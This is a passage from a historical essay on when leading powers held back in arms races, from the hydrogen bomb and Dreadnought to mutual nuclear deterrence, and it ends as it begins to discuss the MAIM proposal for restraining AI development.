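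None of the eight advised the United States to stop competing. In the same report, they recommended atomic weapons for battlefield use, studies of how to produce more bomb material, and continued work on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. Research on boosting would also teach American scientists something about fusion explosions, so it was a form of insurance.

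In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the five commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman against building the bomb at that time. Smyth pointed out that holding back was easier to reverse than going ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly about international controls, and to go ahead if that failed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly" and might alarm Western Europe.

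All five agreed on the technical premises. The Soviet Union knew the basic ideas and could probably build the weapon about as quickly as the United States. By 1956 the Super might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation. It might even leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft. They disagreed mostly about politics and what Moscow would do.

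### Truman's decision and the race that followed

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced on 31 January 1950 that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, he gave the Commission a narrower order than the headlines suggested, which was to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. He also ordered the review that became NSC-68. According to the National Security Council, the officials who recommended that review had asked whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow a successful test. In practice it did, since the United States went straight from its first successful test to developing bombs that aircraft could carry.

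Nobody acted on the suggestion to approach Moscow. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, and they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the design that made the Super possible. Radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate store of fusion fuel, so a small atomic bomb can set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. The main tests came in quick succession.

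| Date | Country and test | Explosive power (TNT equivalent) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States, "Mike" | 10 megatons | First true superbomb, not a practical weapon |
| November 1952 | United States, "King" | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, "Joe 4" | About 400 kilotons | Partly fusion, small enough to deliver |
| 1 March 1954 | United States, "Bravo" | 15 megatons | Superbomb suited to delivery by aircraft |
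| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Over 1 megaton | First Soviet superbomb, dropped from an aircraft |

The first Soviet test comparable to the American Mike test came three years after it. People who defended Truman's decision often put the Soviet Union only about ten months behind, counting from Mike to the Soviet Joe 4 test. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) rejects this comparison because Joe 4 was a big boosted atomic bomb.

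### York's counterfactual

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), and then in his book *The Advisors*, he assumes that the Soviet Union carries on as before despite American restraint. The United States, meanwhile, pursues boosting and larger atomic bombs, and tests the 500-kiloton King by November 1952 at the latest. When the Soviet Union tests Joe 4 in August 1953, it therefore catches up with the United States but does not overtake it. American scientists detect the fusion reactions, and the government starts a crash programme.

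The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At roughly the same pace, an American programme that began after Joe 4 would have produced a superbomb in the spring of 1956. York thinks it would probably have gone faster, because scientists would have had better computers, more theory and the results of the boosting tests. He estimates that the first American superbomb would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

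In what York calls the "worst plausible alternative world", the Soviet superbomb still arrives in November 1955, and the United States is between two months ahead and five months behind. York argues that this gap would not have mattered, because it usually takes several years to go from a prototype to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. In the outcome he thinks most probable, the Soviet superbomb does not arrive until 1957 or 1958, because no American test has proved that a better design exists. The United States would then have kept a substantial lead.

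In York's best case, neither country would have built the weapon before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and the two might then have agreed to forgo it. York gives this much less than an even chance but thinks the possibility was worth a small risk. In the preface to *The Advisors*, he drew the broader lesson that American policies had driven the technological arms race "at a substantially faster pace than was really necessary" for the country's security (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors*, 2011).

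### Objections to York

Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have been useless. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as writing that Soviet leaders would have seen it as "a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have pressed on either way. This is strong evidence against Fermi and Rabi's pledge and York's best outcome, but much weaker evidence against York's other two outcomes, which already assume that Moscow would press on.

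The Soviet programme was also well under way before Truman made his decision in 1950. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, draws on archives that foreign scholars cannot use. He reports that in March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of American ideas for the Super, and that on 10 June the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. American research had therefore already prompted a Soviet programme, and restraint in 1950 would have come too late to prevent it.

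Truman's announcement seems to have sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Soviet scientists had recommended further work in June 1949, but Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project, made no new administrative decisions until the day of the announcement. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the responsible committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days, and that on 26 February the government set a target of 1954 for a one-megaton weapon. A *Research note* in *International Security*, which generally supports York, observes that Soviet writers did not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus. Goncharov's dates are better evidence, although they can't prove that the decision caused the acceleration.

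York's most probable outcome depends on how much Soviet scientists learned from American tests. He thought fallout from Mike might have given them useful clues, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that the debris could have shown that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports evidence from Goncharov that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. But according to Goncharov, Bravo, which came just after they had given up on one of their two main approaches, convinced them that an effective design existed. They discovered radiation compression in March and April 1954.

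York was therefore probably right that American tests helped the Soviet Union, though he emphasised the wrong test. His estimated delay of two years or more seems a little too long. Soviet physicists had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike, and by January 1954 they had sketched one that lacked only the right method of compression. They might still have found that method without Bravo, but later.

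York may also be too confident about the American side. Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for an experiment that was a response to the Soviet atomic test. If the United States had renounced the Super, some of the scientists might have gone back to universities, and the idea might have come later. York assumes that theoretical work would have continued, even though the committee majority wanted the weapon never to be produced.

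The hardest objection to answer is that York argues with hindsight. Holloway notes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before August 1953. Joe 4 gave 27 months' warning of the real superbomb, but Truman could not have counted on any warning. If the first Soviet fusion test had been a true superbomb, the United States would have needed between 25 and 33 months to catch up. It would still have had about 1,700 atomic weapons by the end of 1954, on the government's own count, so a Soviet attack would have been close to suicidal. York makes a good case that waiting would not have led to disaster, but the case that it would have achieved much is weaker.

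### Two leaders that went first

In October 1905 the Royal Navy began building HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service fourteen months later. She had ten heavy guns, where most earlier battleships had four, and steam turbines made her faster than any of them. Britain had far more of the older ships than any other country, so it had the most to lose from making them obsolete, and some senior officers complained about this.

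Fisher's best defence was that another country would soon have built such a ship. Congress had authorised two in March 1905, and in May Japan began building a battleship whose original design had a similar armament. Britain had often dealt with this problem by waiting. In 1858 Baldwin Walker, the official responsible for the navy's ship designs, advised against introducing major changes until a foreign power forced Britain to respond. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a better one in 1860. British yards were still the fastest in the world in 1905, so waiting might have worked again.

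Going first gave Britain a temporary advantage. Germany had to redesign its battleships and widen the Kiel Canal for them, and it didn't lay down its first dreadnoughts until the summer of 1907. But Germany now had far fewer British ships to catch up with. In 1909 fear of German building led the British government to approve eight dreadnoughts in a single year. Britain was still ahead in 1914, with about twenty dreadnought battleships to Germany's thirteen or so, but the race had been very expensive. It is hard to attribute all of that expense to *Dreadnought*, since Germany was already building a fleet against Britain and the new type of battleship was coming anyway.

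The United States had a longer lead with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. It first tested them in August 1968 and deployed them in June 1970. The Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973. American officials wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which a 1972 treaty later strictly limited, and partly because adding warheads was cheaper than adding missiles.

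Some people saw the danger in advance, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend testing. A ban on multiple-warhead missiles would be easier to verify before they were deployed, because each side could watch the other's flight tests, but satellites could not count the warheads inside a deployed missile. The Nixon administration went ahead with the missiles despite the resolution.

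The Soviet Union had larger missiles, so it could eventually fit more warheads on each one. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With single warheads, an attacker would use up all its missiles to destroy 500 silos. With ten warheads on each missile, it could target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles. By the mid-1970s American planners worried that their own silos were vulnerable to such an attack. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when the missiles were deployed, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the implications of "a MIRVed world". Moscow might well have rejected a ban in 1970, when it was behind, but the United States gave up the chance to find out when it chose to deploy first, which gave it an advantage for about five years.

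### Three leaders that held back

#### Battleships, 1921

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised delegates at the opening of a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty large American warships, half of them unfinished. He asked Britain to scrap nineteen and Japan seventeen. The resulting treaty fixed the three countries' battleship fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3 and stopped almost all new construction for ten years.

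Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had the money and shipyards to overtake it, and finishing the ships already on order would have given the United States the more modern fleet. Hughes knew that Britain could hardly afford another race. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so he knew during the talks that Tokyo would settle for the lower ratio if he pressed.

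The United States gave up less in the Washington Naval Treaty than its industrial strength suggests, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for the ships. It also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which made them harder to defend in 1941. The other countries largely kept to the limits on battleships, which take years to build and are difficult to hide, but competition moved to cruisers. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty prevented a battleship race for about fifteen years and saved the American, British and Japanese governments a great deal of money.

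#### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. The country had a working arsenal, and trials in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could be effective over large areas. But officials saw little use for weapons that act slowly and depend on the weather. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Critics of the programme had also argued that by developing such cheap weapons, the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

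The United States destroyed its biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. A treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

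Some Soviet officials seem to have thought that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later wrote that he believed this until he visited the former American sites in 1991. If he was typical, American restraint failed to persuade the Soviets partly because they could not see it. The deception gave the Soviet Union a weapon that the United States lacked and that could have done great harm in a war, though the known deaths from the programme were Soviet. The United States was relying on its nuclear arsenal to deter attacks with the weapon it had renounced, much as Oppenheimer's committee had proposed to rely on atomic bombs.

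#### Anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s

The Soviet Union tested a crude anti-satellite weapon from the 1960s until 1982 and declared a moratorium the following year. The United States was developing a more advanced weapon, a small missile launched from a fighter aircraft at high altitude, and used it to destroy an old American satellite in September 1985. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing. The Air Force gave up the missile in 1988.

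Congress imposed this restraint on an unwilling administration. Supporters argued that the American armed forces relied on satellites more than the Soviet forces did, and so would lose more if both sides had effective anti-satellite weapons. Each country could also track the other's tests in orbit. Neither country stopped related research. In 1986, for example, the American missile-defence programme steered two spacecraft into each other, which was legal because the programme had launched both for that test. The United States lost little by pausing, and the Soviet Union did not resume testing against satellites.

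### The conditions that recur

Four conditions recur in accounts of these decisions: the leader saw little military value in the weapon, could check on its rival, saved money by holding back, and continued research as insurance.

| Decision | Expected military value | Could the leader check on its rival? | Money saved by waiting | Insurance | Held back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought*, 1905 | High | Yes, once building began | Possibly a lot | Fast shipyards | No |
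| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Disputed | Tests, probably; research, no | Unclear | Boosting and theory | No |
| MIRVs, 1970 | High | Yes, before deployment | Little | More research was possible | No |
| Battleships, 1921 | High, but less if rivals stopped too | Yes | A lot | Shipyards and aircraft carriers | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | No | Little | Defensive research | Yes |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1985 | Low if both sides had them | Yes, for tests | Some | Missile-defence research | Yes |

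Restraint does not seem to require verification or a high cost, since Nixon gave up a cheap weapon when cheating was easy. There is better evidence that the weapon must have low military value. In all three cases of restraint, leaders believed that they would be about as safe without the weapon, at least if the rival held back too. But officials who have decided to give up a weapon have a strong reason to call it useless, so this evidence is partly circular. Low military value also helps to explain why the Soviet violation did not lead the United States to resume its own programme.

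Insurance research was present or available in every case, including those in which the leader went ahead, so it can't explain why some leaders held back and others didn't. It does affect how much a leader risks by waiting. In York's calculation, the United States could tolerate waiting because it would have had about as much warning as it needed to catch up. A leader that expects a short warning needs a nearly finished design in reserve, which may look to a rival much like a secret weapons programme. Proposals to slow AI face the same difficulty.

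Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb is hard to reconcile with any list of conditions for restraint. His advisers told him that the bomb's military value was doubtful, that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test and that useful research could continue without a crash programme. If he had taken their advice, historians would probably now cite these points to explain his restraint. He went ahead a few months after the first Soviet atomic test alarmed Washington, when members of Congress were demanding action and most officials expected Moscow to build the weapon regardless. The decisions of 1921, 1969 and 1985 did not follow a comparable shock.

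Six well-known cases are too few to separate the effects of the conditions, and histories may omit leaders that quietly shelved a promising idea. Two of the three cases of restraint also come from a period when the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other, which made it much safer to give up a lesser weapon. The third, the Washington treaty, predates nuclear weapons, and there the leader insisted on a formal agreement that also bound its rivals.

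## What changed once both sides could destroy each other?

By 1969, when Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States could no longer attack the Soviet Union without risking most of its own large cities, and Soviet leaders faced the same prospect. This was mutual deterrence, which proponents of MAIM want to imitate for AI. It gave each government a reason to hold back that was independent of its scruples, its allies or how safe its lead felt.

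### How mutual deterrence works

In the earlier formula for a first strike, π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival. Suppose the rival has 20 missiles in known positions, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the attacker has about a 36 per cent chance of destroying all 20. Against 200 missiles, the chance is less than 1 in 28,000. Even at 99 per cent per missile, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. With the earlier values for damage and cost (100 and 1), winning would then have to be worth roughly 650 to justify a strike.

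In practice the attempts are not independent, because one radar warning might save the whole force and the loss of one command post might doom it. But building more weapons helps an attacker only against targets it can find. A second warhead improves the chance of destroying a missile silo, but no number of warheads will reliably destroy a submarine whose position is unknown. For this reason, both countries put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines from the 1960s.

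Extra weapons also add less and less to retaliation. In 1968 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Congress that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill an estimated 30 per cent of the population and destroy 76 per cent of industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39 per cent but the industrial damage only to 77 per cent. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) cites Britain and France as countries that acted on this. They built enough weapons to get through Moscow's missile defences after absorbing an attack, and did not try to match the Soviet and later Russian arsenal.

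An attacker would need to be very sure that its victim would not retaliate, even though retaliation would do little good for a country that had already lost its cities. If victory is worth 5 and retaliation would do 100 in damage, even a 6 per cent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss greater than the gain. Governments have also tried to make retaliation less dependent on one person's decision. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), President Johnson approved instructions in March 1964 that gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, including a surprise Soviet attack. Such instructions make retaliation more certain, but they require trusting more people with the weapons.

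While one country is far ahead, its restraint depends on its leader's own reasons, and another president might not have shared Truman's or Eisenhower's. Once a rival can retaliate, that threat gives ruthless and scrupulous leaders much the same reason to hold back.

This reason for restraint can fail if leaders don't know that the rival's forces would survive an attack, or if they can't control their own. A leader who thinks war is coming anyway may also want to strike first to reduce the damage, especially if weapons on either side are vulnerable. A crisis can therefore still create a motive for pre-emptive attack, even though mutual deterrence removes most of the motive for preventive attack.

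### The 1961 plan for a disarming strike

In June 1961 the Soviet Union demanded a settlement by December that would have made West Berlin a "free city". The American plan for general war, SIOP-62, was too destructive to be much use in such a dispute. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a memorandum of 5 September by Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, described the plan to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative. The forces on alert, with almost 1,500 weapons, would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population. The full force, with about 3,400, would kill 54 per cent. A Joint Chiefs report that June, described in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), estimated that the full force would kill 108 million out of 217 million, or about half. Planners expected at least 16 million casualties in the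 United States.

Kaysen asked whether a president would really do this if Soviet troops beat back three Western divisions on the road to Berlin. He sketched a smaller first strike. The essential targets were 46 bomber bases, 26 forward bases where the bombers would refuel, and 16 aiming points at intercontinental missile sites. The first wave would skip the forward bases, leaving 62 targets. A third of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, which raised the number to 55. They would fly in low from many directions and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. A second wave would follow an hour later. Most of the American force would stay in reserve, threatening Soviet cities in case Moscow retaliated.

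Kaysen thought the first wave would kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens. If it went well, very few Soviet weapons would be left to hit the United States, but he estimated that even a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because New York and Chicago were so densely populated. He admitted that he could only speculate about whether American threats would persuade Khrushchev to spare those cities.

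Western Europe was in a worse position. American intelligence counted only 10 to 25 Soviet launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, but 250 to 300 for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries (State Department, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*). *Consequences TN War 1961* (1961) estimates that, after a surprise attack that went according to plan, the surviving Soviet weapons could still kill about 35 million Western Europeans.

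Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask about it. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes the questions Taylor passed on from him on 19 September: whether a limited first strike was feasible, whether bombers could spare cities, and whether China could be left out if it was not at war. The next day the head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. Kennedy made no recorded comment on this, but asked how long the Soviets needed to launch their missiles. A week later he learned that a crew on alert with a fuelled missile needed five to ten minutes, and a crew on routine standby up to three hours. Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October. The same month General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 and in effect rejected Kaysen's alternative.

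The plan is evidence that well-informed officials in 1961 thought the United States might be able to disarm the Soviet Union almost completely. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because Kaysen proposed it for use if war had already started over Berlin, and nobody is on record recommending it to stop the Soviet build-up. The American Prospect's *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963?* (1994) argues that officers had presented such a plan to Kennedy in July. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) rejects this reading because that briefing described a Soviet surprise attack and the American response, and the fuller records support the Archive.

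In a draft for Kennedy that September, later published by the State Department, McNamara advised against a "full first strike capability", meaning forces that could dependably disarm the Soviets. He gave three reasons. The Soviets could defeat it fairly cheaply with submarines and dispersed, hardened missiles. They would probably find it intolerable, which risked an arms race. It would also take money from conventional forces. This is a rare case of an official citing provocation as a reason to build less, although his first argument was that the attempt would almost certainly fail. He still wanted enough weapons to attack Soviet bases and missile sites in a war, and expected them to give the United States substantial superiority.

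### The Cuban missile crisis

By McNamara's later count, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads in October 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300. That lead may have helped cause the crisis. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) argues that American superiority and the Jupiter missiles Kennedy had stationed near the Soviet Union made Moscow suspect that Washington was tempted by a first strike. Missiles in Cuba were a quick way for Khrushchev to threaten more American cities. Schwarz writes that the administration had "strongly considered" a first strike in 1961, which is a stronger claim than the documents support. Burr's "briefly considered" fits them better, but Khrushchev had no access to those documents.

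Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what superiority would let them do. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs favoured an air strike. He did not share McNamara's fear that using nuclear weapons in Cuba would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. Others wanted a blockade because it avoided a sudden move that might escalate to general war, but Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade.

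The next day, 21 October, General Walter Sweeney of the Tactical Air Command briefed Kennedy on the air strike. According to the Cold War International History Project (2024), Sweeney described hundreds of sorties on the first day but could not guarantee that they would destroy all the missiles. Kennedy therefore faced the risk, according to The New York Review of Books, that the Soviets might respond with the remaining missiles or move against Berlin, where they were stronger, and he chose the blockade.

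Kennedy's rejection of an attack that his senior officers recommended looks like restraint by a leader with an enormous lead, but he was also deterred. The Soviet Union could not have won a nuclear war or inflicted anything close to equal damage, but it could probably have destroyed several American cities, and that was enough to deter him. McGeorge Bundy later wrote that any political leader would consider it a catastrophic blunder to bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities. If he was right, deterrence begins to work long before the weaker side has forces that strategists would call secure, because the stronger side can't be certain of destroying every weapon.

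Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. The United States also had overwhelming conventional strength in the Caribbean, so one cannot tell from the outcome how much its nuclear lead contributed.

### From stalemate to treaties

Each year the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret committee of the National Security Council, estimated how a nuclear war would turn out. The National Security Archive has published the committee's summaries. In 1962 the committee still expected the balance after a war to favour the United States. In 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States launched first. Kennedy heard the results on 12 September and concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

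The American stockpile was then still several times larger than the Soviet one. Parity does not require equal numbers, and by Kennedy's reckoning the two sides had reached it about seven years before the Soviet Union caught up in the usual counts. The United States stopped adding land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, at 1,054, although it could have afforded more, and the Soviet Union overtook it around 1970. The United States' willingness to stop is some of the best evidence that mutual deterrence can restrain development, though the country soon began putting several warheads on each missile.

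The next danger to the stalemate was missile defence. Suppose a first strike destroys 950 of a country's 1,000 warheads. The attacker's 100 interceptors would have been nearly useless against all 1,000 but might stop most of the remaining 50. Missile defence is therefore most valuable to the side that attacks first, so a rival has reason to treat it as a threat. When McNamara explained this to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. Over the next few years Soviet leaders accepted the American argument, or at least decided that they did not want to compete with American defences.

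In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreements reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side could check compliance by satellite, because the large radars took years to build. The United States was probably ahead in the technology, so it gave up a possible advantage, though many scientists doubted that the American system would work. In 1969 the system had survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tied vote.

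A separate interim agreement froze missile launchers for five years at roughly their existing numbers, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land. It did not limit bombers or warheads, in which the United States led. In theory, mutual deterrence made the gap in launchers unimportant, but Congress demanded that future treaties not give the United States lower limits, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 set equal ceilings. The Senate never ratified it, although both governments roughly kept to its limits until 1986. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when it was more worried about small arsenals such as North Korea's.

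### Does nuclear superiority pay?

If a larger arsenal wins disputes, a leader has reason to keep its advantage even when it can't use the weapons. In 2013 two studies in the same issue of *International Organization* seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether larger arsenals do win disputes.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) begins with brinkmanship, in which each side in a crisis accepts a growing risk of war until one gives way. Suppose that getting its way is worth 5 to each side, and that nuclear war would mean a loss of 50 for the stronger side and 100 for the weaker side. The stronger side should stand firm until the risk of war reaches 5/55, or about 9 per cent, while the weaker side should give way at 5/105, or about 5 per cent. Superiority helps in this example because it limits the damage to the stronger side. The advantage disappears if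 both sides would lose about 100 in a war. It also disappears if the weaker side cares twice as much about the dispute, since its limit is then 10/110, again about 9 per cent.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear threats are hard to make believable. Nuclear weapons are a poor tool for seizing disputed territory intact, and a state that used them would face serious consequences. A target therefore has reason to doubt that a nuclear-armed state would use them merely to enforce a demand.

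| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 52 pairings of states in crises between nuclear powers | More than 200 threats meant to change the status quo, 1918–2001 |
| Advantage measured | Having the larger arsenal | Having nuclear weapons at all |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals | The target complied without the challenger having to use force |
| Result | Superior states did better | Nuclear states did no better |

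The studies mostly address different questions. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and a state can succeed in his data by keeping what it has. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and count only demands for change. The targets in their data often have no nuclear weapons. Both results could be true if a larger arsenal helps a state resist pressure but rarely helps it take something new. Kroenig stressed the differences between the studies' variables in a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva.

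Each sample also has a weakness. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, Kroenig reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their goals. But his 52 pairings include each confrontation twice, once from each side, and the same few countries recur, so they contain much less information than 52 separate events would. Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases but few nuclear successes. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear-armed states succeeded 10 times in 210 threats, and at a lower rate than other states.

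That lower rate may not mean nuclear weapons are useless for coercion. Strong states may ask for more, and weak targets may give in before anyone makes a threat, leaving only the stubborn ones in the data. A contributor to Duck of Minerva pointed out that Sechser and Fuhrmann used this reasoning to explain why conventional strength seemed not to matter in their results, and that it applies equally to nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, make this selection effect their main objection to both camps. If either side could have backed out earlier, the disputes that remain are between sides well matched in strength and commitment, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals.

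Later work has not settled the matter. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* calls the 2013 results inconclusive and presents a study in which superiority does help states make successful threats. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, re-examined Kroenig's result and attributed it to forces that can survive an attack, which fits mutual deterrence theory better. *Threading the Needle* (2025) limits the benefit of superiority to targets that are weak in conventional forces but far ahead in nuclear ones, and finds that superior states often make nuclear threats as a last resort rather than out of confidence. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the findings disagree because crises work in different ways, so small choices about cases and coding change the answer.

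I would not put much weight on any of these estimates, but the evidence suggests that a larger arsenal never dependably extracted concessions from another nuclear power. It does not show that the larger arsenal was worthless, and governments that thought it might help had a reason to keep building.

### The search for a way out

The United States continued to care about the nuclear balance after both sides could retaliate. Rational governments should not, according to a strong version of the theory of mutual deterrence, which *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises before turning to its critics. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, show that during and after the Cold War the United States developed intelligence capabilities for tracking and targeting submarines and mobile missiles, the two kinds of weapon that were supposed to be safest.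 Long and Green think these efforts had important successes, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe.

The United States listened for Soviet submarines with networks of underwater microphones and sent its own submarines to follow them. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet navy increasingly kept its missile submarines close to home, where it could protect them. American engineers were also making missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. The historian Njolstad titles the conclusion of his history of American nuclear policy "A continuous search for superiority".

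Following some submarines in peacetime is much easier than destroying all of them within minutes. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, lists other obstacles to a disarming strike, including unreliable missiles, warheads that destroy one another as they arrive, and the possibility that the other side launches on warning. Long and Green's evidence therefore doesn't show that an American president could have won a nuclear war, but it does show that one side kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability, and that mutual deterrence restrained the use of weapons much more than their development. *The Standstill Conundrum* warns that abundant sensors and better data analysis may make mobile forces easier to find, which could bring back a one-sided lead.

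Soviet leaders had some idea of the danger. The National Security Archive notes that they feared an American first strike much as Americans feared a Soviet one. Some Soviet officers wanted the ability to pre-empt, but Kosygin and other political leaders rejected it. The American war plan also kept a pre-emptive option, even after Kennedy had concluded that striking first would bring no advantage.

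Restraint in using nuclear weapons did not end other conflict between nuclear rivals. When General Leon Johnson, who directed the 1963 study, told Kennedy that nuclear war was impossible between rational governments, Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that this belief could tempt one side to push the other too far. The two superpowers went on arming opposing sides in wars from Vietnam to Angola. In 1999, a year after both India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized Indian positions near Kargil in Kashmir, and the two armies fought for about two months. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, but they may have limited it, since India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir.

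Explicit nuclear threats did become less common. Burr and Kimball (2022) find in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that such threats and higher alert levels have both been rare since the Cuban crisis. One exception came in October 1973, when the United States raised its alert level to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East.

In the nuclear cases, leaders showed different kinds of restraint in different phases of the race. What sustained that restraint and how it could fail also differed by phase.

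| Phase | Kind of restraint | What sustains it | How it fails | Nuclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided lead | In use; almost none in development | The leader's doubts about winning, its norms and its allies | The odds improve, or a new leader weighs the reasons differently | United States, 1945–49 |
| Lead running out | In use, but only sometimes | Fear of a wider war, and doubt that an attack would gain much time | Preventive attack or sabotage, sometimes on weak evidence | Held back: United States towards the Soviet Union, 1950–53, and China, 1963–64. Attacked: Israel in Iraq, 1981 |
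| Mutual vulnerability | In use of nuclear weapons; in development mainly by agreement | Forces that would survive to retaliate | Accident, escalation in a crisis, or technology that exposes hidden forces | United States and Soviet Union from about 1963; India and Pakistan, 1999 |

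## Would the threat of sabotage hold back the leader in AI?

In the Cold War, mutual deterrence restrained the United States only once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. A country that trails in AI might be able to restrain the leader much sooner, by threatening to sabotage the leader's most advanced projects before they succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think it already describes the position of the United States and China, though it can only restrain governments that recognise it.

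### How MAIM is meant to work

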